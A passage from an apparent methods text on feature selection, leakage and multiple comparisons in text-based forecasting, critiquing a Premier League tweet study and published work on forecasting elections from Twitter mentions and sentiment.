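Chi-square and information gain can also rank rare words differently. The next table compares the bigram that appeared before three matches with one that appeared before 40 of the 80 matches.

| | Common bigram | Rare bigram |
|---|---|---|
| Present before home wins | 24 | 3 |
| Present before other results | 16 | 0 |
| Chi-square | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.029 | 0.039 |
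| G² | 3.22 | 4.28 |
| Exact p-value | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Chi-square gives the common bigram a slightly higher score, while information gain gives the rare one a much higher score. The last row comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways the matches could have fallen and needs no approximation. By this test, the rare bigram is the weaker evidence, because three matches picked at random would all have gone the same way about a quarter of the time. Yet the rare bigram's G² of 4.28 is above 3.84, the usual threshold for a p-value of 0.05.

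The standard thresholds for both scores assume reasonably large counts. Moore notes that either score can be unreliable when expected counts are below five, and the rare bigram's expected count is 1.5. Expected counts this low are typical in text. Moore looked at pairs of English and French words that appeared in matching sentences of Canadian parliamentary debates more often than chance would predict, and 93.2 per cent of the pairs had expected counts below five.

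If the outcome is also rare, chi-square can greatly exaggerate a word's association with it. Only 190 of the Reuters reports were about poultry. About 6.6 of them would contain "export" if the word and the topic were independent, but 49 did. The chi-square score is 284, while the information gain converts to a G² of only about 123. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, traced the problem to the normal approximation behind chi-square. For a word expected 0.1 times in a text of 100 words, the true probability of seeing it at least once is 0.095, but the approximation gives 0.0022, which makes the word's appearance seem about 40 times less likely than it is. The same distortion is likely when researchers look for words that precede stock market crashes, which are also rare.

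As a precaution, researchers often drop every word that occurs in fewer than a minimum number of cases. Yang and Pedersen found that keeping the most widespread words worked about as well as choosing them by information gain for sorting news. *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions* (2018) argues against dropping rare words, using more than 200,000 TripAdvisor reviews, because a word like "ghastly" is rare but tells the reader a great deal. However, a few examples provide little evidence that a word is informative, even when it is. News that a goalkeeper is injured, for instance, may precede only one match in the sample. A researcher can count all such reports as one feature, whoever the player is, but must then decide in advance which words belong together.

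### False finds among thousands of words

A p-value of 0.005 sounds convincing for a bigram that the researcher had picked beforehand. It is much less convincing for one that came out of a search. If 10,000 bigrams have no connection with the results, then on average

10,000 × 0.005 = 50

of them will still score about 7.9 or more. The best of the 10,000 would typically reach about 15. The average of 50 holds even though bigrams overlap, but because they overlap the false finds come in clusters. When "come on" scores well by luck, "on you" probably will too.

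In a more extreme case from Moore, two words each occur once in 500,000 pairs of sentences, and both occur in the same pair. This has a p-value of 0.000002, but the parliamentary data had 391 million possible pairings of such words, so about 780 of these coincidences should occur by chance.

One remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of bigrams, which keeps the chance of any false positive below about 5 per cent. For 10,000 bigrams, this requires a chi-square score of roughly 21. A bigram present before 40 of the 80 matches would then have to precede at least 31 home wins, and few real signals in football are that strong.

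Stanford NLP's *Assessing χ2 as a feature selection method* (2008) argues that a few useless terms rarely matter in text classification, and that the ranking of terms matters more than whether each one passes a significance test. That is reasonable with 800,000 news reports, where the informative words rank highest, but with 80 matches the ranking is mostly noise. Suppose that 20 further bigrams have a real association with home wins, about as strong as the one in the first table. In any given set of 80 matches, roughly half of them would score above 7.9, so the researcher would keep about 10 real associations and 50 false ones, and couldn't tell them apart by their scores.

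### Leakage from choosing words too early

False finds would do limited harm if the test exposed them. Whether it does depends on when the researcher chooses the words.

With so few matches, researchers usually use cross-validation rather than set some aside purely for testing. They split the matches into groups called folds, train the model on all the folds but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been left out once. In leave-one-out cross-validation each fold is a single match, so 80 matches require 80 rounds, each training on 79 matches and forecasting the other.

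It is a mistake to rank the bigrams on all 80 matches first and then cross-validate only the model. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) calls this "a particularly common error". It is a form of leakage, because each match's result has already helped decide which bigrams the model can use to forecast that match. Leaving the match out of the training data afterwards doesn't undo this.

Suppose the bigram in the first table is unrelated to the results, and the researcher keeps bigrams that score above 7.6. If the researcher calculates the scores once, on all 80 matches, the bigram scores 7.91 and is kept. The rule "home win if present, another result if absent" then appears to be right in 52 of the 80 matches, or 65 per cent. Suppose the researcher instead recalculates the score for each forecast, leaving out the match being forecast. Leaving out a match that the rule gets right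 lowers the score to 7.5 or less, so the bigram is dropped. Leaving out a match that the rule gets wrong raises the score to 8.4 or more, so the bigram is kept. All of the rule's apparent success therefore came from matches that had helped to select the bigram. Recalculating for each match penalises borderline bigrams like this one, but a bigram strongly associated with the results is kept every time.

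When there are thousands of candidate words, using the test cases to help choose among them can greatly inflate the measured accuracy. *Common pitfalls*, in the manual for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with 200 cases, 10,000 features and two possible outcomes, all generated at random. Selecting the 25 best features on all the data before splitting it gave an accuracy of 76 per cent on the test cases. Selecting them on the training cases alone gave 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

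Selecting features on all the data inflates results most when the sample is small. Smialowski, Frishman and Kramer (2010), in *Pitfalls of supervised feature selection*, ran similar tests with only 20 features and between 10 and 1,000 cases. When the labels were random, selecting on all the data raised the AUC by about 0.5 in the smallest datasets, which is nearly the full difference between guessing and perfect prediction. With 1,000 cases, the increase was about 0.04.

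Choosing the words again in every round, using only the training folds, removes this leakage. The lists will differ from round to round, as *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) points out, and that makes the results harder to interpret. This variation is also informative, because a bigram that makes the list in 78 of 80 rounds may be worth explaining, whereas one that is often missing probably isn't.

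The number of words to keep needs the same treatment. A researcher who tries every list length from 1 to 35 and reports the best score has used the test results to make a choice. Nested cross-validation avoids this with a second, inner round of cross-validation inside each training set, where the researcher compares the options before touching the match to be forecast. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the number of models this requires as

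K₀ × (Kᵢ × M + 1),

where K₀ is the number of outer folds, Kᵢ the number of inner folds and M the number of options. With 80 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 140 options that is 56,080 models, which sounds like a lot but is manageable when each has fewer than 80 rows of training data.

A researcher can also check the procedure by shuffling the results among the matches and repeating every step, including word selection. The shuffled results have no real connection to the text, so if accuracy stays high, information about the test results has leaked into the selection or training.

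### Shrinking weights instead of dropping words

Regularisation deals with overfitting in a different way. The researcher keeps all the words but makes the model pay for large weights. For logistic regression this means choosing the weights w to minimise

−log L + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|),

where L is the probability that the model assigns to the actual training results and λ sets the price. At λ = 0 the model is free to overfit. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the forecasts depend less on the accidents of the sample, at the cost of underrating words that do matter.

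This version, called the L1 penalty or lasso, also selects words, because it sets many weights to exactly zero. The L2 penalty, or ridge, uses squared weights and rarely sets any to exactly zero. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the L1 penalty but only 0.0001λ to the L2 penalty, so under L2 even a tiny improvement in fit is enough to keep a word in the model.

Regularisation's main advantage over chi-square is that it considers the words together. If supporters always write "come on you reds", "come on", "on you" and "you reds" all get the same chi-square score and take up three places on a short list, although the second and third add nothing. Under an L1 penalty, spreading weight over all three has no benefit. A regularised model can also use a word that is informative only in combination with others, which chi-square would miss because it scores each word separately.

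Selecting features can make predictions worse. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, reports an experiment on other kinds of data in which dropping a properly nested selection step raised the AUC from 0.610 to 0.682. The step had kept the 100 features with the best t-test scores and evidently discarded useful ones. Short lists are easier to check, though. Someone can read 15 bigrams and judge whether they make sense, which is hardly possible with 10,000 small weights.

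Neither approach can supply information that the data lack. *A Case Study*, from an online textbook, describes a researcher who had about 10,000 measurements on each of 150 samples, in two equal groups, and hoped to classify them with 80 per cent accuracy. A regularised regression and a random forest, both properly cross-validated, stayed just under 60 per cent. The researcher then used all the data to pick the 300 measurements with the best t-test scores, and a plot showed the two groups almost perfectly separated. The textbook shows that the same procedure also gives good separation on random numbers.

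### The Premier League study

Kampakis and Adamides combined most of these techniques when they tried to forecast whether English Premier League matches would end in a home win, an away win or a draw. They used nearly two million tweets from the final weeks of the season, between 21 March and 11 May 2014. They scored every unigram and bigram by chi-square and by information gain, and tested lists of 1 to 35 terms for each side. All clubs shared one list for home matches and another for away matches.

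A comparison model used 12 statistics for each club instead of tweets, including average goals, corners and shots on target, squad market value and the number of past league titles. A third model used both the tweets and the statistics.

Kampakis and Adamides tried four types of classifier, and a random forest did best on the tweets. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the matches. They estimated its accuracy from the "out-of-bag" error, which tests each match using only the trees that did not train on it. They did this 100 times with different random seeds. The most accurate forests used 11 to 15 bigrams per side, chosen by chi-square, and forests with longer lists were less accurate.

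| Features | Best classifier | Mean accuracy | Lowest to highest | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Random forest | 65.6% | 56.3–74.7% | 0.25 |
| Club statistics | Naive Bayes | 58.9% | 50.6–64.4% | 0.239 |
| Both | Random forest | 69.6% | 64.4–74.7% | 0.28 |

Kampakis and Adamides give the combined model's accuracy as 75 per cent in their text. That is the highest figure in the table, rounded up. The mean of 69.6 per cent is the fairer summary.

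The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy expected if the model made the same number of forecasts of each kind but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means the forecasts are no better than chance, and 1 means they are perfect. A model that always forecasts the most common result gets 0, however often it is right.

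Kampakis and Adamides don't report pₑ, but rearranging the formula gives about 54 per cent for the tweets, 46 per cent for the statistics and 58 per cent for both together. The tweet model was therefore about 11 or 12 points better than chance, and the statistics model about 13. The tweet model's lead in accuracy comes almost entirely from its higher chance level. Kampakis and Adamides suspected the forest was forecasting the most common result too often.

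These figures also imply a baseline missing from the table, the accuracy of always forecasting the most common result. Chance agreement is a weighted average of the shares of home wins, away wins and draws, so it can't be higher than the largest of the three. For it to reach 58 per cent, at least about 58 per cent of the matches must have had the same result. Forecasting that result every time would have done about as well as the club statistics did. That share is surprisingly high, since home teams usually win fewer than half of Premier League matches, and the paper gives no breakdown of results that would explain it.

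The sample was also small. Kampakis and Adamides don't state the number of matches, but the lowest and highest accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of correct forecasts out of 87 (65 out of 87 is 74.7 per cent, for example). With 87 matches, the standard error of a 65.6 per cent accuracy is about 5 percentage points. The tweet model beat the statistics model by about six matches, and combining the tweets and statistics gained three or four more. Suppose the tweet and statistics models differed on 20 matches, with the tweet model right in 13 and the statistics model in 7. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

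The ranges in the table do not measure this kind of uncertainty. The ranges for the random forests come at least partly from the random seeds, which change the trees but not the matches. Naive Bayes uses no random seed, and Kampakis and Adamides do not explain why its accuracy varies between 50.6 and 64.4 per cent.

Leakage is a more serious worry. Kampakis and Adamides do not say that they chose the terms again inside each fold. They describe ranking the terms and then testing the models on lists of different lengths, which suggests that they ranked the terms once, using all the matches. The out-of-bag method would not have prevented this, because it leaves a match out when training some of the trees but not when choosing the words. They also picked the best results after seeing the scores. There were 140 ways of building the lists (two kinds of term, two scoring methods and 35 lengths),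 not counting the different classifiers and their settings, while the statistics model had a single fixed set of features.

On random data, this kind of leakage can produce better scores than Kampakis and Adamides got from tweets. The 76 per cent accuracy in scikit-learn's demonstration corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5, twice the tweet model's 0.25. The two exercises differ in too many ways to conclude that leakage explains the football result, but the tweet model's score is not evidence against it. Kampakis and Adamides concluded from the success of bigrams that tweets contain information too complex for single words to capture. Leakage would also favour bigrams, because there are many more of them and so more chances that some match the results by luck.

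They don't list the winning bigrams either, or say what kind of information helped. It could have been injury news, the supporters' mood, or a manager's name or club slogan that simply identified the stronger teams. In that last case, the tweets were an indirect measure of league position. They also don't say when they stopped collecting tweets for each match. If some came from after kick-off, the model may have used reports of the score, although its accuracy would then probably be well above 65 per cent.

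Kampakis and Adamides suggested training on one season and forecasting the next. This would settle most of these questions, because a word list fixed in May cannot contain anything about results in August.

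## Elections: counting mentions and scoring sentiment

The simplest way to forecast an election from social media is to count how often people mention each party and read its share of the mentions as its share of the vote. If mᵢ is the number of mentions of party i and the researcher counts k parties, the forecast for party i is

sᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + … + mₖ).

Counting mentions needs no word list, labelled posts or data from earlier elections. It treats praise and abuse alike, and someone who posts 50 times counts 50 times. The forecast also depends on which parties the researcher includes, because each party's share is its mentions divided by the mentions of all included parties.

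### Germany in 2009

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues applied this method to the German federal election of 27 September 2009. They collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September that named any of the six parties in parliament or their leading politicians. The parties were Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens.

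The parties ranked in the same order by mentions as by votes, and the mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.65 percentage points. The final polls from six institutes had somewhat smaller errors. Tumasjan and colleagues concluded that the number of tweets alone "comes close to traditional election polls".

They also analysed the tone of the tweets, but did not use it in the forecast. They machine-translated the tweets into English, then used a program called LIWC to count words linked to anger, certainty and ten other categories. Some of the results were plausible. Tweets about the SPD's candidate for chancellor, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, contained more tentative language than those about other politicians, and he was sending mixed signals about coalition partners at the time.

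The accuracy of the counts was surprising, because only 4 per cent of the users had written more than 40 per cent of the messages. Tumasjan and colleagues suggested that the large number of participants might have made the tweets as a whole more representative.

### The Pirate Party dispute

Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the analysis with tweets they collected themselves. They found 178,825 mentions of the six parties over the same dates, compared with 102,666 in the original data. They could not explain the difference because the original paper did not describe its collection method in enough detail. The parties' shares were still similar, and the MAE was slightly lower, at 1.51 points.

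They then added the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet policy and had many active supporters online. The table shows each party's percentage of mentions and votes, first among six parties and then among all seven.

| Party | Mentions (six) | Votes (six) | Miss | Mentions (seven) | Votes (seven) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 28.6 | 29.0 | 0.4 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 9.8 |
| CSU | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
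| SPD | 22.6 | 24.5 | 1.9 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| FDP | 17.2 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Left | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Greens | 14.2 | 11.4 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| Pirates | – | – | – | 34.8 | 2.1 | 32.7 |
| **MAE** | | | **1.5** | | | **9.4** |

The Pirates' 34.8 per cent share amounts to about 95,000 mentions, more than half as many as the other six parties combined. Including these mentions in the total cuts every other party's share of mentions by about a third. The CDU, for example, falls from 28.6 per cent to 28.6 × 0.652 = 18.6 per cent. Including the Pirates hardly changes the other parties' vote shares, because few people voted for them. The forecast is therefore 32.7 points too high for the Pirates and too low by roughly the same total for the other six.

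Changing the dates had a smaller effect than changing the parties. Jungherr and colleagues tried seven periods with the original six parties, and the original dates gave the lowest error. Extending the period to election day raised the MAE from 1.51 to 2.13, and using only 17 to 19 September raised it to 3.34. Even that was slightly lower than the MAE of 3.75 that Gayo-Avello calculates for repeating the previous election's vote shares.

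The original team defended its conclusions in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2011), arguing that the data and analyses supported them well. Its choice of parties was at least partly defensible, because its first paper describes the six as the parties represented in parliament, and a forecaster could have applied that rule before the vote. But the rule depends on the results of the previous election. Jungherr and colleagues suspected that polls had also influenced the choice, and argued that a method that needs polls to determine which parties to ignore is not an independent alternative to them.

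Four years later, in 2013, the same rule would have left out Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a new party that won 4.7 per cent of the vote, and kept the FDP, which lost all its seats.

### Sentiment and opinion polls

Mention counts don't reflect what people say, a weakness that counting positive and negative posts separately should address. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) tried this in *From Tweets to Polls*, using a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009. They tested whether the tone of tweets about a subject rose and fell with opinion polls on it, but did not try to forecast an election result.

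For each day t they calculated

xₜ = (tweets with the topic word and a positive word) / (tweets with the topic word and a negative word),

using a list of about 2,800 positive and negative words. The ratio jumped about from day to day, so they replaced it with a moving average over the previous k days:

MAₜ = (xₜ + xₜ₋₁ + … + xₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / k.

They also looked at volume, the share of all tweets that contained a candidate's name. These are the main correlations:

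| Twitter measure | Poll | Smoothing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, "jobs" | Gallup economic confidence | 15 days | 0.73 |
| Sentiment, "job" | Gallup economic confidence | 15 days | 0.10 |
| Sentiment, "economy" | Gallup economic confidence | 15 days | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, "obama" | Obama's job approval, 2009 | 15 days | 0.73 |
| Sentiment, "obama" | Support for Obama, 2008 election | 15 days | −0.08 |
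| Volume, "obama" | Support for Obama, 2008 election | None | 0.52 |
| Volume, "obama" | Support for Obama, 2008 election | 15 days | 0.79 |
| Volume, "mccain" | Support for Obama, 2008 election | 15 days | 0.74 |

More smoothing gave higher correlations. When O'Connor and colleagues also shifted the "jobs" series in time to find the best match with Gallup's poll, the correlation was 0.72 with a 7-day average, 0.76 with 15 days and 0.79 with 30. Averaging removes daily noise but leaves fewer independent observations, since a year contains only about 24 separate 15-day periods. Obama's approval rating also fell fairly steadily during 2009, so almost anything else that declined that year would have correlated with it.

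The choice of topic word matters even more. Sentiment in tweets containing "jobs" tracked economic confidence, but sentiment in tweets containing "job" did not, and O'Connor and colleagues could not work out why after reading some of the tweets. The "jobs" result was also unstable. When the model learned only from earlier data, sentiment predicted economic confidence poorly until mid-2009, then markedly better. Twitter's traffic grew about fiftyfold over the two years, so the people tweeting at the end were probably quite different from those at the start.

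In the 2008 US presidential campaign, the sentiment of tweets about Obama had almost no correlation with his support in the polls (−0.08). Tweets naming him did become more common as his support rose, but so did tweets naming his opponent, John McCain. A forecaster who took mentions of McCain as a sign of support for him would have had the direction wrong. O'Connor and colleagues thought that both names became more frequent when there was election news, most of which was good for Obama that year.

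Later accounts have sometimes overstated the study's success. Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2019), in *Social Media and Electoral Predictions*, write that tweet sentiment correlated well with Obama's support during the 2008 election. In the study, the volume of tweets correlated well with his support during the election, and sentiment correlated well with his job approval the following year, but sentiment during the campaign did not correlate well with his support.

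### Testing both methods on six American races

In 2011 Panagiotis Metaxas, Eni Mustafaraj and Daniel Gayo-Avello applied both methods to six contests from the 2010 US elections. They counted the tweets that named each candidate, then scored the same tweets with a word list and calculated vote shares from the scores. Gayo-Avello gives the results, with MAEs in percentage points:

| State | Counts: winner | MAE | Sentiment: winner | MAE |
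|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Wrong | 6.3 | Right | 1.2 |
| Colorado | Wrong | 24.6 | Right | 12.4 |
| Nevada | Right | 2.1 | Wrong | 4.7 |
| California | Right | 3.8 | Wrong | 6.3 |
| Kentucky | Right | 39.6 | Right | 1.2 |
| Delaware | Wrong | 26.5 | Wrong | 19.8 |

Each method picked the winner in three of the six races, the average expected from random guessing. Tweet counts correctly predicted that Rand Paul would win in Kentucky, but they put his share of the vote at around 95 per cent, and he won about 56. In Delaware they predicted a win for Christine O'Donnell, a Republican who had become nationally famous for a television advertisement that began "I'm not a witch", but she lost by about 17 points.

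Six races are too few to show that a method has no skill. But a researcher who studied only Nevada and California could easily have reported that mention counting worked, and one who studied only Massachusetts and Kentucky could have reported the same of sentiment. Gayo-Avello adds that researchers tend to publish their successes and not their failures. The Massachusetts test was also flawed because it included tweets from 20 January, the day after the vote.

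These results supported three objections to the field as a whole: researchers made their forecasts after the event, compared them with weak baselines, and made arbitrary choices. For example, the period over which they collected data ranged from one week to three years in the studies Gayo-Avello reviewed, and nobody had a convincing reason for preferring one length to another.

The next table gives the MAEs behind Gayo-Avello's comparison of published forecasts with the previous election's vote shares.

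| Election | Previous result | Mention counts | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | – |
| US, 2010 (the six races above) | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | – |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 or 1.33 | 2.00 |
| French president, second round, 2012 | 4.70 | – | 3.26 |
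| French parliament, first round, 2012 | 4.68 | – | 2.38 |

Sentiment forecasts were more accurate than the previous election's result in five of six elections, compared with three of six for mention counts. However, the Irish and Dutch sentiment methods also used opinion polls, so their accuracy does not come from tweets alone. The two French forecasts are better evidence for sentiment because they used a classifier trained on labelled posts and no polls.

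The French presidential result shows that even this baseline can be too easy to beat. François Hollande won the two-candidate second round with 51.6 per cent. Predicting a tie would have given an MAE of 1.6 points, half that of the Twitter forecast, although it would not have identified the winner. All the forecasts in the table are retrospective.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

O'Connor and colleagues knew their word list misclassified many tweets. It counted the verb "will" as positive, for instance, because the list included the noun, as in "strength of will". They expected such mistakes to cancel out over thousands of messages, but that works only if the method makes similar mistakes about each candidate.

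On the day of the 2008 presidential election, a website called TwitVote asked people to tweet how they had voted. Gayo-Avello used these declarations to check the votes he inferred from the same users' earlier tweets using a word list and a mention count. The word list was right for 88.8 per cent of the users it classed as Obama voters, but for only 17.7 per cent of those it classed as McCain voters.

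About 86 per cent of TwitVote's users had voted for Obama, so a user randomly labelled an Obama voter would have been labelled correctly about 86 per cent of the time, and one randomly labelled a McCain voter about 14 per cent. The word list was only slightly more accurate than random labelling. Assigning users to the candidate they mentioned most often was less accurate than random labelling for both men.

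Local errors can also cancel out, making a forecasting method look more accurate nationally than it is. If a party wins 60 per cent of the vote in one constituency and 20 per cent in another of the same size, a forecast of 40 per cent in both gets the party's overall share right but is wrong by 20 points in each constituency. Tweetminster, a British website that followed politics on Twitter, came close to the parties' national vote shares in its forecast for the 2010 general election, but it was right in only 69 per cent of constituencies.

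The score of 69 per cent is lower than a forecast that every party would hold its seats would have achieved in 2010. Fewer than a fifth of seats changed hands that year, so that forecast would have been right more than 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy at constituency level matters because constituency results decide who governs under Britain's electoral system.

### Attention or support?

The failures in Delaware and with the Pirates suggest that mentions do not measure voting intention. Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*, argue that they measure attention. Pollsters ask everyone the same question about how they will vote. But people tweet about a party for many reasons, including a debate, a scandal or someone else's joke, so a tweet shows only that they were thinking about the party.

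If mentions measure attention rather than support, they could still predict some election results, because popular parties usually get more attention. Attention and support differ when a small party has noisy supporters or a large one has an uneventful campaign. A correlation between mentions and votes in one election would therefore not be enough to show that mentions measure support. Researchers would also have to check whether mentions follow attention more closely.

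Jungherr and colleagues made that check with 1.39 million tweets from the 12 weeks before the 2013 German election. The number of mentions varied far more than the polls did. On a typical day 434 tweets named the FDP, but on its busiest day 18,465 did. The party's total was probably so high because its poor result in a recent state election in Bavaria attracted media coverage. It received nearly 17 per cent of all party mentions but 4.8 per cent of the vote.

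The opinion polls predicted the result with an average error of little more than 1 point. Assuming that parties would repeat their 2009 results gave a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3.6 points for those that had stood then. The MAE was 7.4 points when the forecast was the share of tweets that named each party, and 9.7 when it was the share of hashtags. Jungherr and colleagues also calculated the error for each day separately, and choosing a different period would not have made the Twitter forecasts accurate.

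Counting only positive tweets made the forecasts less accurate. The researchers measured tone in three ways: reading a sample of 6,479 tweets, using an automated method that estimates the overall proportions of positive and negative posts, and counting hashtags such as "#cdu+", which German users added to show approval. The mean absolute errors ranged from 13 to 17 percentage points. Together, the AfD and the Pirates received 78 per cent of the approving hashtags but 7 per cent of the vote.

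The poor result for the tweets that people had classified by hand is the most informative, because it can't be blamed on software that misses sarcasm. In Germany in 2013, enthusiasts for two small parties wrote a large share of the positive tweets. Better sentiment analysis, which Gayo-Avello had hoped would improve election forecasts, would not have corrected for this. A forecaster would need information about who the users are in order to reweight them.

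### The case for mention counts

Defenders of the method can accept that tweets measure attention and still argue that attention predicts votes. The best-known evidence is *More Tweets, More Votes* (2013), by Joseph DiGrazia, Karissa McKelvey and colleagues. They studied 795 races for the US House of Representatives in 2010 and 2012 and found that candidates with a larger share of the tweets tended to receive a larger share of the votes. The relationship remained after they allowed for incumbency, the district's usual party preference and media coverage.

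Their evidence covers hundreds of races rather than a single German election, and it avoids the problem of choosing which parties to include, since nearly every district has one Democrat and one Republican. However, they fitted their model after the results were known, and a statistical relationship can be real without making forecasts noticeably better.

Incumbency shows why. Suppose that sitting members win 90 per cent of their races and attract more tweets than their challengers in 80 per cent, and that tweets contain no other information about the result. The candidate with more tweets would then win in

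0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

or 74 per cent of races, well below the 90 per cent for always choosing the incumbent. Allowing for incumbency in a regression, as DiGrazia and colleagues did, shows that tweets carry some extra information. The forecaster still needs to know how many more races that information would get right.

In the available studies, social media text improves election forecasts modestly at best. Gayo-Avello describes a study by Avishay Livne and others of tweets by about 700 candidates in the 2010 US elections. A model using information from outside Twitter correctly predicted 81.5 per cent of the outcomes, and adding the content of the tweets raised this to 83.8 per cent. Huberty's model no longer outperformed predictions based on incumbency once he used it for real forecasts.

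The evidence from Facebook is more favourable. Skoric and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Matthew MacWilliams that counted how many people interacted with congressional candidates' pages by liking, sharing or commenting. A model that included these counts did better than one that used only incumbency and the area's usual party preference. This is the right comparison, and the result suggests that counting participation may be more useful than counting mentions.

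Skoric and colleagues offer another defence. They accept that the people who post don't represent the electorate, but argue that politically active people often form opinions before everyone else does. If so, sentiment in tweets should shift before polls do. O'Connor and colleagues found that sentiment in tweets mentioning "jobs" matched later economic confidence polls better than earlier ones. But past polls still predicted later ones slightly better than the tweets did.

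### Retweets as a sign of support

A retweet may be closer to an endorsement than a mention is. Skoric and colleagues cite research by Mustafaraj and others, who interpret retweeting as a sign of trust in the writer and agreement with the message. Someone who mentions a politician could be a supporter or an opponent, but someone who regularly passes on that politician's messages is more likely to be a supporter.

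There is good evidence that retweets reveal people's political leanings. In a 2011 study described by Gayo-Avello, Michael Conover and others linked users who had retweeted one another and divided the resulting network into closely connected groups. These groups identified users' leanings more accurately than classifiers trained on the text of their tweets. In Gayo-Avello's 2008 data, by contrast, counting mentions had been less accurate than guessing.

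Knowing which side retweeters support is not enough to forecast an election. They may be too young to vote, live in another country or stay at home on election day, and a well-organised party can ask its supporters to retweet everything it posts. Retweet counts also have the Pirate Party problem, because a small party with unusually active supporters will have too high a share of retweets even when every retweet is a sincere endorsement.

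### The meta-analysis of 74 studies

In *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020) combined the results of 74 published studies of elections and opinion polls. On average, the social media forecasts were less accurate than conventional surveys. For vote shares, the average mean absolute error was 4.8 percentage points.

Methods for forecasting elections from social media can be divided into those that use sentiment and those that use "structure". Structure includes counts of mentions, retweets, likes and followers, as well as measures of a candidate's position in a network of users. Some studies reported the mean absolute error (MAE) of their forecasts, and others reported R², the proportion of the variation in results that a model accounts for. A good forecast has a low MAE and a high R².

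| Method | Average MAE | Estimates | Average R² | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from word lists | 6.4 | 30 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Sentiment from machine learning | 3.6 | 74 | 0.41 | 51 |
| Structure | 5.0 | 103 | 0.62 | 114 |
| Word lists and structure | 4.8 | 5 | 0.61 | 22 |
| Machine learning and structure | 2.1 | 20 | 0.82 | 4 |

Combining machine learning with structure has the best average on both measures, although the R² comes from only four estimates. The comparison between the two kinds of sentiment analysis is less clear, because machine learning has a much lower MAE than word lists but also a much lower R². This can happen when a method has a consistent bias. If it gives every incumbent 10 points too many, its raw forecasts have a large MAE, but a regression fitted to them can correct the bias and may still have a high R². The two sets of figures also come largely from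 different studies, so the differences may reflect how hard the elections were to forecast as much as how good the methods were.

The political system made little difference to the MAE. The average was 4.8 points under proportional representation and 4.3 under other electoral systems. It was 4.9 in full democracies, 4.1 in flawed democracies and 4.6 in hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features. These gaps are small compared with the variation between individual forecasts. In the earlier version of the review, which covered 45 studies, the MAEs had a standard deviation of more than 4 points.

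R² varied more, from 0.53 in full democracies to 0.83 in hybrid regimes, with authoritarian regimes at 0.60. The figure for hybrid regimes rests on 11 estimates, some of which may come from the same study and therefore the same election. This makes it weak evidence that social media is more informative where polling is harder.

The averages may also overstate how accurate the methods are. Studies that found no predictive power are less likely to be published, and most published studies report how well a method fits results that were already known. Skoric and colleagues grouped the estimates by method, platform, outcome and political system, but not by whether the researchers had made the forecast before the vote.

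## Elections: estimating votes user by user

Counting mentions gives the most weight to the people who post most. A pollster counts each person once, then adjusts for the kinds of people the poll failed to reach. Researchers can do the same with social media if they classify accounts instead of posts. They need to estimate how each user will vote and which part of the electorate the user belongs to, although few tweets state either.

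### Tying tweets to polls

An earlier approach still used the tweet as its unit but weighted words using opinion polls. State polls in the US are scarce, and most cover competitive states. To fill the gaps, Beauchamp's *Predicting and Interpolating State‐Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (2017) combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign with more than 100 million political tweets that he could assign to a state. A regularised linear regression identified words whose use rose and fell with the candidates' support in the polls. He could then use the word weights to estimate support in states and on days without a poll.

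*Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (O'Connell, 2016), an article from Beauchamp's university, reports that the estimates tracked the polls and could predict the next day's results. They worked best around the televised debates, when many people were reacting to the same event. They also had the right winner in all but two of 24 states, but this is weak evidence because only Indiana and North Carolina changed sides between 2008 and 2012, so repeating the 2008 winners would have missed two states at most. Because Beauchamp trained the model to reproduce polls, it would also reproduce any error that the polls shared.

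*Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (2016) came closer to counting people by calculating the daily ratio of users favouring Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, based on tweets labelled by a classifier trained on hashtags. The researchers scaled, shifted and delayed this series to fit the national polling average from June to the start of September 2016, then used it to predict the average seven days ahead. The RMSE was 52 per cent lower than for a constant forecast equal to the average of the polls over the whole training period. The latest poll average would have been harder to beat than either this constant or the three-week linear trend that the researchers also tried.

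### Turning accounts into survey responses

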